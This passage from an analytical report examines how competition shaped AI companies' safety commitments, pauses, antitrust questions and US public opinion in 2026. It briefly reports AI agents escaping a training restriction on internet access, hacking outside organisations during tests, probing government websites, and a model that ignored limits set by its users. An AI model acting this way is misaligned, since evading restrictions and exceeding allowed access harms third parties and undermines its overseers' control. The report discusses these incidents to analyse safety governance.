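About 96 percent of the staff in Trask's count did not sign *Pacing the Frontier*. Some presumably disagreed with it, but others may never have seen it, may dislike public statements, or may have feared their managers, and the list doesn't show which reasons applied. Almost everyone signed the 2023 letter, so a missing name was conspicuous, and some of the 700 may have signed because their colleagues had.

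On 28 July, 267 of the letter's 1,134 signers, nearly a quarter, were anonymous. Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the letter, so their staff had little reason to fear their employers' reaction, although they might have worried about future employers, the press or online harassment. The list gives each anonymous signer's employer, so a researcher could check whether anonymity was more common at Google and Meta. If it was, fear of managers would be a likely explanation, and those companies would probably have more supporters who did not sign.

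The public warnings also come from fewer people than their number suggests. Coxon, Hubinger, Steele and Kirsch had all signed the July letter, so their September statements do not show that concern had spread to new people. Two of the thirteen people who signed in 2024, Neel Nanda and Daniel Ziegler, signed again in 2026. Staff could speak more openly by 2026. No current OpenAI employee signed under their own name in 2024, but hundreds did in 2026, including the company's chief scientist.

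When the most worried researchers leave a company, the remaining staff are less worried on average, even if nobody has changed their mind. OpenAI has lost many such researchers to Anthropic, including Leike, which probably explains part of the gap between the two companies' shares of signers. Anthropic was itself founded by a group of OpenAI employees who left in 2020 and 2021, partly over differences about safety. The new company gave cautious researchers another place to work, but it also added a competitor.

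## How companies chose between speed and caution

Workers and investors can press a company to hurry or to wait, but its executives and directors decide. In public decisions made in 2026, Anthropic weakened a safety promise, citing its rivals' conduct, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each delayed work on new models. A company's stated reasons are not always its real ones, so the timing of each decision and what the company gave up matter as much as the explanation.

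### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. PC Gamer quotes the company as writing that the rules required it "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models outgrew its safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still committed the company, whatever its rivals did, not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risks acceptable.

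Under these rules, a model that crossed a danger threshold needed stricter safeguards before Anthropic could go further. In May 2025 the company introduced such safeguards for models that might help people with modest resources to make chemical or biological weapons. It did this alone and considered the burden reasonable.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February, replaced the unconditional promise. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do whatever others do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the recommendations alone. Its remaining promises to delay depend on its competitors:

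| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and release until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs |
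| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The promise in the top row binds Anthropic only when it has clear evidence that it is ahead, so when in doubt it may carry on. Amodei has since written that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which suggests that the promise will seldom apply. The table omits the most dangerous situation, a close race in which at least one rival has weak safeguards. In that case, Anthropic promises to explain itself but does not promise to wait.

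Anthropic may judge that AI systems like its own create a high risk across the industry, and still go ahead partly because its rivals' systems would be dangerous anyway. It must then publish how its models and safeguards compare with its rivals', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects from continuing and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument about rivals plays a major role in the decision, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

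In a hypothetical example, five companies each add one percentage point to the risk of a disaster. Each can truthfully say that stopping alone would lower the risk only from 5 percent to 4, and that it would lose its influence over the others. If all five accept that argument, nobody stops and the risk stays at 5 percent. Anthropic might still be right that its departure would raise the risk, if its safety research or lobbying removes more than one point, but every company has a reason to believe this about itself.

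### Anthropic's reasons for the change

In the policy, Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem, like the prisoner's dilemma that rival companies' workers face. If one company paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic (2026) also blamed unclear evidence, the political climate and the difficulty of the strictest safeguards. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A laboratory trial took so long that more powerful models were available by the time it ended. Governments had turned towards economic competitiveness. The research organisation RAND had judged that protecting a model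 from the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

A monopolist would also have faced unclear tests and hackers it could not stop, but it could have waited. Competition discourages waiting, so it probably influenced Anthropic's decisions even where the company gave another reason. Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider, according to Firstpost.

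*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research centre GovAI, calls the revision the most significant so far. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic cannot. Anthropic defends the change by saying that it always called the policy a living document, and that it changed the rules openly before reaching the level at which they would have become impossible to follow. Changing the rules openly is more honest than breaking them quietly, but a promise restrains a company very little if the company withdraws it just before it becomes hard to keep.

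Anthropic has since softened the change. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July, adds that the company would "strongly consider pausing" in situations the table does not cover. The policy also redefines a highly capable model. One test is whether Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Another is whether AI progress has doubled in speed, probably in part because of automated research.

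Anthropic may be close to meeting that second test. METR, which Anthropic invited to study its internal data and interview staff, estimated in November that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). METR thought that help from AI explained much of the increase. The estimate doesn't show that Anthropic has met the test, which concerns progress in overall capabilities and compares it with the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much. If Anthropic decided that it had met the test, its promises about highly capable models would take effect.

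### OpenAI's clause on riskier rivals

OpenAI has a comparable rule in its Preparedness Framework, the policy by which it decides what safeguards a dangerous model needs. In April 2025, OpenAI announced that if another leading developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". It would first have to:

- confirm that the risks had really changed;
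- acknowledge the adjustment publicly;
- judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- keep its safeguards at a more protective level, presumably than the rival's.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared. OpenAI later published a second framework to explain how it complies with new laws, and wrote there that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. However, OpenAI promised in August 2026 to rewrite its safety rules, so the wording may not last.

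On paper, OpenAI's rule is stricter than Anthropic's. OpenAI must keep its safeguards unless a rival's release gives it reason to relax them, while Anthropic has to delay only if evidence about its rivals requires it. But a single careless company can trigger OpenAI's clause, and OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the conditions. If every careful company adopted the clause and interpreted it loosely, their safeguards could all fall to just above those of the least careful developer. The condition about overall risk should prevent that, as long as each company counts the effect of the others' adjustments as well as its own.

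### Pauses after the incidents of 2026

Several companies slowed down in the second half of 2026, after their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the incidents. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed its models' attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic then reviewed 141,000 test runs and reported on 30 July that its models had hacked three organisations. In August Meta said that one of its Muse models had hacked another company after an outside tester set up an experiment wrongly. Google disclosed three more intrusions in September, after an inquiry by *The Wall Street Journal*.

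| Company | What it delayed | For how long | A rival's release around then |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some training of its latest models, and its largest planned run | Two weeks for the training, until 28 August for the run | Grok 4.6 (SpaceXAI), 12 August |
| Anthropic, August | Outside cyber tests and its riskier training environments | Several weeks | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI), 3 September |
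| Meta, by mid-September | A Muse model | Unclear | |
| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and other work in which its most capable models use tools | No fixed end | Gemini 4 Argon (Google), 30 September |
| OpenAI, October | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled, with GPT-6.2 Astra following on 17 November | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic), 9 November |
| Anthropic, November | The start of training for its next model | At least six weeks | Too early to say |

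The training OpenAI paused in August was reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving scores. OpenAI attributed its September pause to an incident on September 20, when an agent in a training run got around a restriction on internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents in the summer, when OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident that it had better safeguards.

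OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the limits its users had set. The company had planned to release it in October, so customers waited two and a half to seven weeks longer for a newer Astra. The release of GPT-6.2 suggests that OpenAI had resumed at least some of the paused work by mid-November, although it could have done much of the training before the pause.

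Rivals released models while OpenAI waited, but companies usually prepare a release for months, so the dates do not show that anyone hurried to take advantage. Stronger evidence would be a rival bringing a launch forward, or customers switching because OpenAI had nothing new to offer. OpenAI appears to have lost little, since its revenue from corporate customers doubled in the third quarter, which included its August pause.

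OpenAI and Anthropic also slowed at roughly the same time in August, so neither lost as much ground as it would have by slowing alone. They did not need an agreement, because the incidents gave both the same reason to stop. A company considering a pause cannot usually count on such favourable circumstances.

### Anthropic's delay in November

On 30 November, eleven days after the listing, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would begin training its next model in January instead of November, although no incident had forced the delay. He said the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by then. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models and will wait 14 days before letting a newly trained model work on AI research, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

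Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company is using the delay to work on safety and security. The company has moved dozens of technical staff to this work and is moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. It has also set up restricted computing clusters that make its models harder to steal, and has fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its own systems.

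Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are a few months apart and Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind. A company three months ahead of its nearest rival would give up half its lead. Although his essay calls for more caution, he ruled out stopping altogether, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

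Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent that day, to $106.45, adding about $1.8 million to the holding of a worker whose shares had been worth $10 million at the listing price. In Gan's model, a company that arrives six weeks late loses just under 4 percent of its expected payoff, so one might have expected the shares to fall.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, links the rise to the announcement. But other news that day also helped, including the reports about encryption and Anthropic's entry into a stock index. Investors may also have taken the delay as a sign that the next model would be powerful, or expected the stricter laws Amodei asked for to hurt smaller rivals more. The delay at least did not provoke a sell-off, which gives executives one counterexample to the fear that shareholders will punish any caution. Nolan adds that the AI safety community,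 once Anthropic's closest ally, has grown more critical of the company, so its caution has not satisfied the people who asked for caution.

### The attempt to slow down together

Amodei had first proposed a joint slowdown in "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay he published on 12 September. According to Holland & Knight's summary, the plan starts with independent evaluators inside each company, who would have the same access as employees to its systems, training and safety practices. The companies would then coordinate their pace, and finally countries would cooperate. Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators regardless of what other companies did.

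Within hours, Sam Altman and Elon Musk had replied. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would match the promise on evaluators. Musk, whose company makes Grok, wrote that Amodei was right. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among those who endorsed some version of the idea. They agreed on the principle, but Anthropic and OpenAI promised something each could do alone, and it did not limit anyone's speed.

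Three days after the essay, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested that the industry did not need a joint slowdown and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model by itself. Loupia (2026) reports in *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* ("The AI giants want to slow down") that Zuckerberg argued buyers punish companies for unsafe products, and that the investor David Sacks accused the companies behind the proposal of acting like a cartel.

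On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Each company agreed to maintain internal safety controls, hire an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for the subject. Trump called the accord morally binding and said he would appoint someone to oversee it, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The companies made no promise about speed, so Gan expects the accord not to slow the race, and Meta could sign it without accepting Amodei's argument.

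Then, on 30 November, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI separately asked for stricter regulation, citing their companies' recent pauses, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026). Amodei's proposal would require companies to assess risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and regulators could block those with unacceptable risks. He also wants the law to require evaluators inside the companies, limit the use of AI to build its successors, and control the pace of development.

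Congress has passed no such law, though *United States*, Tam's survey of the emerging rules, describes several bipartisan bills that would require audits, incident reports or the means to shut down a dangerous system. States have moved faster. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require independent audits from 2028.

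### What US law forbids rivals to agree on

The companies cannot simply agree among themselves to slow down, because the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output as illegal almost automatically. They judge many other agreements by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

Suppose two companies each conclude that their next model needs eight more weeks of testing. Each may lawfully wait and announce that it is waiting. But if their chief executives agree that both will wait, a court could find that they agreed to limit output, even though the delay for customers would be the same. By this reasoning, the pauses of August 2026 were lawful as long as each company decided alone.

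An agreement between AI companies to slow down may break antitrust law even if its motive is good. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered an engineering society's rule that barred members from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous buildings. The Court answered that a defendant cannot justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Companies that defended a joint slowdown by saying that racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument.

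Loupia also cites a 2021 case in which the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler to limit the development of technology that cleans diesel exhaust. The case shows that authorities can treat an agreement to slow technical progress as a cartel, even when it does not concern prices. AI companies would say that their own agreement differed because it did more for the public, whereas the carmakers had agreed to do less than they could have.

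The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives some antitrust protection to rivals who do research together. Courts must weigh the benefits of their project, and if the companies notify the authorities, anyone who sues successfully can recover only their actual losses instead of three times as much. The Act was not written for rivals who agree to do less research.

By 21 September, nine days after Amodei's essay, the four companies whose leaders had backed pacing faced a suit claiming that they had illegally coordinated a slowdown. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports the claim that the slowdown could harm paying subscribers. The plaintiffs will have to prove an agreement, and chief executives who express similar opinions in public have not necessarily made one. The pauses the companies announced also differed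 in length and purpose, which makes a common plan less likely.

### The request for an exemption

Amodei had asked in his essay for a waiver that would let rival companies discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Companies then approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal agencies that enforce competition law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes him: "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". He meant that the companies might be building a barrier against newcomers, the motive that Dossier saw behind the staff letter.

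Other officials were friendlier but also saw no need for an exemption. Stanley Woodward, who oversees competition cases at the Department of Justice, said that any company with a concern would get a meeting. Jonathan Kanter, who once led the same division, said that the law does not prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety and security. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor, said that existing laws already deal with dangerous or defective products.

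Woodward alluded to a 2014 statement assuring companies that they could share technical information about cyber attacks. By analogy, OpenAI could tell Anthropic how its agents escaped from a test environment, so that Anthropic could close the same gap, but it could not safely share its next model's release date. Mondaq notes that the statement does not necessarily settle the questions Amodei raised about pace, capabilities and release dates.

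The Department of Justice is reportedly considering new guidance. Companies can also describe a plan to the department through its business review process and learn whether it intends to challenge the plan. A favourable answer would give them some reassurance but would not prevent customers from suing.

In mid-November, contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were still debating whether agreements to slow new capabilities need an antitrust exemption or are already legal. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse and propose their own way to organise safety talks until the federal government takes the lead.

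The officials and Amodei are partly answering different questions. Kanter's point is about companies sharing what they know about a danger, while Amodei wants them to agree to go slower. A law that limited every company's speed would avoid the antitrust problem, because obeying a statute is not an agreement between companies. Anthropic's conditional promises also avoid it. The company has publicly said it will match its rivals' safeguards if all of them have strong ones, which gives them a reason to be careful without an agreement. But this works only if the rivals believe the promise, and Anthropic replaced its previous one.

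### How competition can reward caution

Zuckerberg's argument has some merit. A company that sells AI agents to banks and hospitals loses customers if the agents delete files or ignore instructions. GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its limits, which made it a poor product as well as a dangerous one. OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason to hold it back. Kanter similarly said that AI companies "do not need to coordinate in order to deliver safe and secure products".

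Competition can also spread safety rules, because a company that wants the support of cautious customers, staff or regulators cannot easily let a rival look much safer. Anthropic hoped that its original policy would start a "race to the top", in which companies try to outdo each other's safeguards, and it says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. OpenAI matched Amodei's promise on evaluators the same day his essay came out.

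These rewards depend on what outsiders can see and who bears the harm. An OpenAI test harmed Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part. Buyers notice an unreliable agent within days, but they cannot tell when a model has raised the chance of a catastrophe by one in ten thousand, and nearly all of that harm would fall on other people. Competition therefore does much more to reward everyday reliability than to reduce shared hazards. Reliability and safety overlap, because a model that ignores small limits today may ignore important ones later, but a company can make its products pleasant and dependable without making its research any safer.

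The other argument for competition is that it keeps any one company from controlling the technology. If several companies offer similar models, customers can leave one that abuses its position, and governments can compare what the companies tell them. A joint slowdown could weaken this protection, because the leading companies would decide together how fast everyone's technology improved and would share an interest in keeping newcomers out. But having several companies doesn't protect against a disaster that harms everyone, since one careless company can cause it. Legal limits on every company could preserve both competition and caution, if lawmakers avoided rules that only the largest companies could afford to follow.

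### Did competition cause these decisions?

Competition caused a company's decision if the company would have decided otherwise without its rivals. Nobody can observe that directly. The companies' explanations may be true, but they are weak evidence because companies would give the same ones if they were false. A company that abandons a safety promise would rather blame its rivals than its wish for profit, and a company whose next model is late because of a chip shortage or disappointing results would rather cite safety.

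Documents from the time of the decision would be better evidence. If Anthropic's executives debated the policy in February 2026 with a forecast of how many customers they would lose during a six-month pause, competition clearly played a part. The reports that Anthropic must publish when it relies on its rivals' conduct would show some of this reasoning, though the company writes them itself. A lawsuit could force companies to hand over internal messages that they would not otherwise publish.

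Researchers could also check where each company stood relative to its rivals whenever it tightened or loosened its safeguards. If competition drives these decisions, companies should loosen their rules when rivals catch up and slow down when they are ahead or their rivals have slowed too. Most of the pauses of 2026 came soon after incidents, which suggests that alarm, embarrassment or fear of regulation mattered more than changes in the lead. But half a dozen decisions by three companies are too few to tell these motives apart.

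New laws may provide a cleaner comparison, because they apply to rivals at the same time. If companies adopt stricter safeguards than New York requires once they know that their rivals must meet the minimum too, competition was probably holding them back before. If they do exactly what the law requires, or were already doing it, their response will provide little evidence about the effects of competition.

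Anthropic may have to decide in January whether to start training while its security work is unfinished and a rival has just released a stronger model. Extending the delay would hurt the company, so doing it would be strong evidence that its caution can withstand competition. If it instead started training and lowered the standard it set in November, that would be about as clear a sign as outsiders could get that the rival was the reason. If the work is finished on time and no rival has moved ahead, the company can start training, and outsiders won't learn which it would have chosen.

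## What opinion surveys show the public wants

Korinek and Balwit's judgment of two competing AI companies depends on what society broadly agrees on, and opinion polls are the most direct evidence of that. In several polls from 2025 and 2026, most Americans said AI was developing too fast. Fewer polls asked what people would give up to slow it down.

### How many people think AI is moving too fast

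The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 American adults from 24 to 28 September 2026. Sixty-four percent thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8 percent too slowly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026), while 27 percent thought the pace was about right (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

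*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports almost the same result from a Pew Research Center survey in February, in which 63 percent of 5,119 adults said that AI was advancing too quickly. In May, 71 percent said so in an Economist/YouGov poll, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). The attack on Hugging Face and the companies' pauses all happened between the Pew and AP-NORC polls, so most people who worry about the pace were probably already worried before those events.

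Pew let people answer "not sure", and 16 percent did. AP-NORC's three answers add up to 99 percent, so it evidently did not offer that option. About the same share said "too quickly" in both polls, but in Pew's only 19 percent called the pace about right and 2 percent called it too slow. If opinion did not change much between February and September, many of the people who say they are content with the pace when they can't answer "not sure" have no real view of it.

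Respondents also have to decide what "too fast" refers to. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. A six-month delay in the next models from OpenAI and Anthropic would do little to protect his job.

### What people would give up for caution

Some pollsters made people choose between caution and something else they might want. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) describes a 2025 poll that Gallup ran with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American competitiveness. Fox News has asked registered voters two similar questions, reported in Balara (2025) and in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026).

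| Poll | Cautious answer | Other answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | Keep rules on safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | Develop AI as quickly as possible, even if that means fewer rules | 80% to 9%, 11% unsure |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Develop AI carefully, to manage risks to the US | Develop AI rapidly, to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% |
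| Fox News, May 2026 | Regulation should put protecting the public first | Regulation should put promoting innovation first | 80% to 19% |

Gallup's answer options did not mention China, and 9 percent of adults chose speed. In the Fox News poll that did mention China, about 20 percent of registered voters chose speed. Mentioning China may therefore double support for speed and still leave it a small minority. The comparison is rough because the two polls sampled different groups and because few people like to say they are against being careful. A cleaner test would split one sample randomly in half and ask both halves the same question, mentioning China to only one.

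*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports an April poll of 2,702 registered voters by Change Research, a firm that does much of its work for Democratic campaigns. A majority preferred stricter rules even after being told that these might cause the United States to lose its lead over China.

However, 79 percent of Americans in the Gallup poll said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Since 80 percent wanted to keep the rules even if that slowed development, at least 59 percent must have held both views. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) reports the same combination in a CBS News/YouGov survey of 2,051 adults in mid-September 2026. People wanted to slow AI down but not stop it, and most also thought the United States must develop it faster than China. Dario Amodei took much the same position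 when he delayed Anthropic's next model but ruled out stopping.

Americans' wish to lead in AI is weaker than Gallup's figure suggests. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), based on 3,488 adults in June, found that 43 percent thought American leadership extremely or very important and another 34 percent somewhat important. The total, 77 percent, is close to Gallup's figure, but almost half of those people chose only "somewhat". Many Americans may also be mistaken about who is ahead. Amodei says Chinese models lag behind American ones, but 36 percent of Americans believed that China was more advanced, 12 percent believed that the United States was, and a third were not sure.

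The prospect of medical advances makes people more hopeful about AI, but it does not seem to make many of them want it sooner. In a 2026 survey of 1,330 adult citizens by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg center, fewer than two in ten expected AI to be good for the country over the next decade, and medical research was the one exception to the pessimism, according to the Miami Herald. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports that only 23 percent wanted companies to develop AI quickly to speed breakthroughs if that meant making mistakes. But "breakthroughs" is abstract, and patients might answer differently if asked about a treatment for their own illness and told how many months a slower pace would delay it.

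Support for a policy can depend heavily on the alternative a poll offers. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a poll of 1,007 likely voters by an advocacy group that favours stricter rules. Its wording deserves suspicion, but one of its comparisons is useful because it shows how wording affects the answers. When the only alternative was a data centre with no AI rules, 57 percent wanted to ban new data centres in their area. Support for the same ban fell to 38 percent when the alternative was a data centre whose owners had to meet safety standards. About a third of the ban's apparent supporters therefore preferred rules to a ban. Some people who tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast may likewise want better supervision more than later releases.

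### Parties, age groups and countries

In the AP-NORC poll, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans said AI was developing too quickly. Republicans care more about the US lead in AI. In Pew's survey, 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats said it was extremely or very important.

Trust in regulators seems to depend on which party holds the presidency. Between 2024, under a Democratic president, and 2026, under a Republican one, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI rose from 54 to 74 percent, while the share of Republicans fell from 70 to 61 percent. The public as a whole trusts companies slightly more than the government. In Gottfried and colleagues' poll, 59 percent had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, the same as two years earlier, and 67 percent had little or none in the government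 to regulate it.

Adults under 30 are the most likely to expect AI to harm society (48 percent, against 37 percent of those aged 50 or over), and in the AP-NORC poll they were also more worried than people over 60 about its speed. Yet in the Fox News poll of May 2026, 66 percent of voters under 30 put protecting the public ahead of innovation, compared with 88 percent of those aged 65 or over. This may be because young people have less faith that regulation would prevent harm. Gallup (2026) reports that Americans cooled towards AI this year after warming to it for two, and that the change was largest among young adults.

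Half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2025, up from 37 percent in 2021, according to *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026). Concern was lower in many of the 24 other countries where Pew asked. The question wasn't about speed or rules, so the answers don't show whether people in those countries would accept faster development or weaker regulation.

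### Where society agrees and where it splits

Korinek and Balwit's partial ordering covers only choices on which society broadly agrees, and several polls suggest what those choices might be. In June 2026 the polling company Verasight asked 1,690 adults about specific safety rules. *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), its report on the poll, reports more agreement on these rules than on almost any other question about AI. The table lists the results with those of other polls, starting with the choices on which people agree most.

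| Choice | Answers | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| Should AI safety be subject to rules at all? | 97% yes | Gallup, 2025 |
| Should companies have to publish safety-test results? | 89% yes | Verasight, June 2026 |
| Should independent reviewers check the most powerful systems before release? | 89% yes | Verasight, June 2026 |
| Should each company be allowed to write its own rules? | 16% yes | Gallup, 2025 |
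| Is keeping AI under human control a high priority for the government? | About 80% yes | AP-NORC, September 2026 |
| Is competing with China a high priority for the government? | Slightly under half yes | AP-NORC, September 2026 |
| Should the US coordinate AI regulation with other countries or act alone? | 51% coordinate, 49% alone | Fox News, May 2026 |
| Which party would handle AI better? | 23% Democrats, 21% Republicans, 39% neither | AP-NORC, September 2026 |

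People broadly agree on safeguards but not on how fast companies should develop AI. If 89 percent counts as near-universal agreement, a company that skipped an outside review to beat a rival to market would go against society's preferences, which Korinek and Balwit would call social misalignment. But a company that passed every review could develop its next model as fast as possible without going against any preference that people broadly share. The 64 percent majority for slowing down, which falls to 54 percent among Republicans, is not broad agreement. The answer "too fast" also doesn't show which of two possible release dates society prefers.

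People who agree that there should be rules can also disagree about who should make them. In the Gallup poll, 54 percent wanted the government to write the rules and 53 percent wanted companies to write a shared set together, so some people must have chosen both. Shared rules that limited the pace of development might conflict with competition law. For testing, 72 percent wanted independent experts, 48 percent the government and 37 percent the companies themselves. The AI Policy Institute found that voters preferred required reviews of the most capable models to voluntary ones by 65 to 22 percent. This suggests that the White House Accord, which is voluntary, falls short of what most people want, although it does provide for outside auditors.

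### Researchers, investors and executives

AI researchers are much more hopeful about AI than the public, but they worry about many of the same things. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 4,260 researchers in 92 countries, carried out in the summer of 2024, that reused some questions from British polls of the year before. Among researchers, 87 percent thought that AI's benefits matched or outweighed its risks, compared with 57 percent of the British public. Fewer than 1 percent of researchers could see no way for AI to improve people's lives, but 36 percent of the public said this. Both groups chose the same three harms most often: disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime.

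When the researchers were asked what worried them most, only 3 percent named human extinction or a similar catastrophe. The other 97 percent may still take that danger seriously, because each person named only one worry. The survey predates the incidents of 2026, only 7.6 percent of the people invited took part, and 77 percent of those who did worked at universities or research organisations. Four in ten disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible and 29 percent agreed, according to Tech Brew (2025). Gallup found much less support for speed among the American public, at 9 percent, but its question also mentioned weaker safety rules.

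*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked AI researchers and the American public identical questions about hypothetical AI systems that have experiences of their own, so the two groups' answers can be compared directly. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), the public averaged 0.81 on whether governments should regulate such systems now, and the researchers averaged −0.09. The gap was smaller on whether developers should put safeguards in place now, with the public averaging 1.43 and the researchers 0.79. Researchers seem to object more to early regulation than to early safeguards.

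Investors and executives have answered the same questions as the public too. Just Capital, a nonprofit that rates companies on their treatment of workers and communities, surveyed 1,000 adults, about 100 professional investors and 105 senior executives in April 2026. Just Capital's *Mid-Year 2026 American Public, Investor, and Corporate Leader Perspectives on Responsible AI* (2026) gives these results, among others:

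| View | Public | Investors | Executives |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be a net positive for society within five years | 70% | 76% | 90% |
| Lower prices should be one of the top three uses of profits from AI | 57% | 46% | 40% |
| Companies should spend more than 5% of their AI budgets on safety | 59% | 56% | At most 46% |
| Companies should spend more than 5% on workers whom AI displaces | 58% | 43% | 17% |
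| Data centre operators should compensate local communities | 76% | 77% | 73% |

The survey included about 100 investors, so their percentages can easily be 10 points off, and it cannot show whether their views on safety spending differ from the public's. Investors were slightly more likely than the public to want profits from AI reinvested in the workforce (67 against 63 percent). Executives differed more from the public. Their top choices were research (72 percent) and payments to shareholders (54 percent), and the 41-point gap on displaced workers is far too large to be chance. Professional investors usually own shares in many companies, which may be why their answers were closer to the public's than the executives' were. But the questions concerned companies that use AI, and Just Capital did not recruit its executives from AI developers, so the results are only indirect evidence of what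 Anthropic's or OpenAI's owners want.

Small samples also make the changes between Just Capital's surveys unreliable. The share of investors who named safety as a top concern fell from 62 to 50 percent early in 2026 and then returned to 62. Just Capital attributes the fall to strong share prices and the recovery to alarming events such as Anthropic's announcement of a model it thought too dangerous to release. But Just Capital (2026) warned in April that it had recruited the first two groups of investors differently, so part of the fall may only reflect a difference in who answered.

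Just Capital's respondents were more optimistic than Pew's, partly because Just Capital interviewed only people who use AI or take some interest in it, about 80 percent of those it approached. Even if all the people it excluded were pessimistic, 56 percent of all adults would still expect a net benefit, whereas Pew found that only 16 percent expected AI's effect on society over 20 years to be positive. Most of that difference must come from the questions. Pew let people answer "equally positive and negative" or "not sure", and 44 percent did. A large part of the public apparently has no firm view of whether AI is good or bad, so a pollster who omits those options can report a majority.

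### The public as customers and savers

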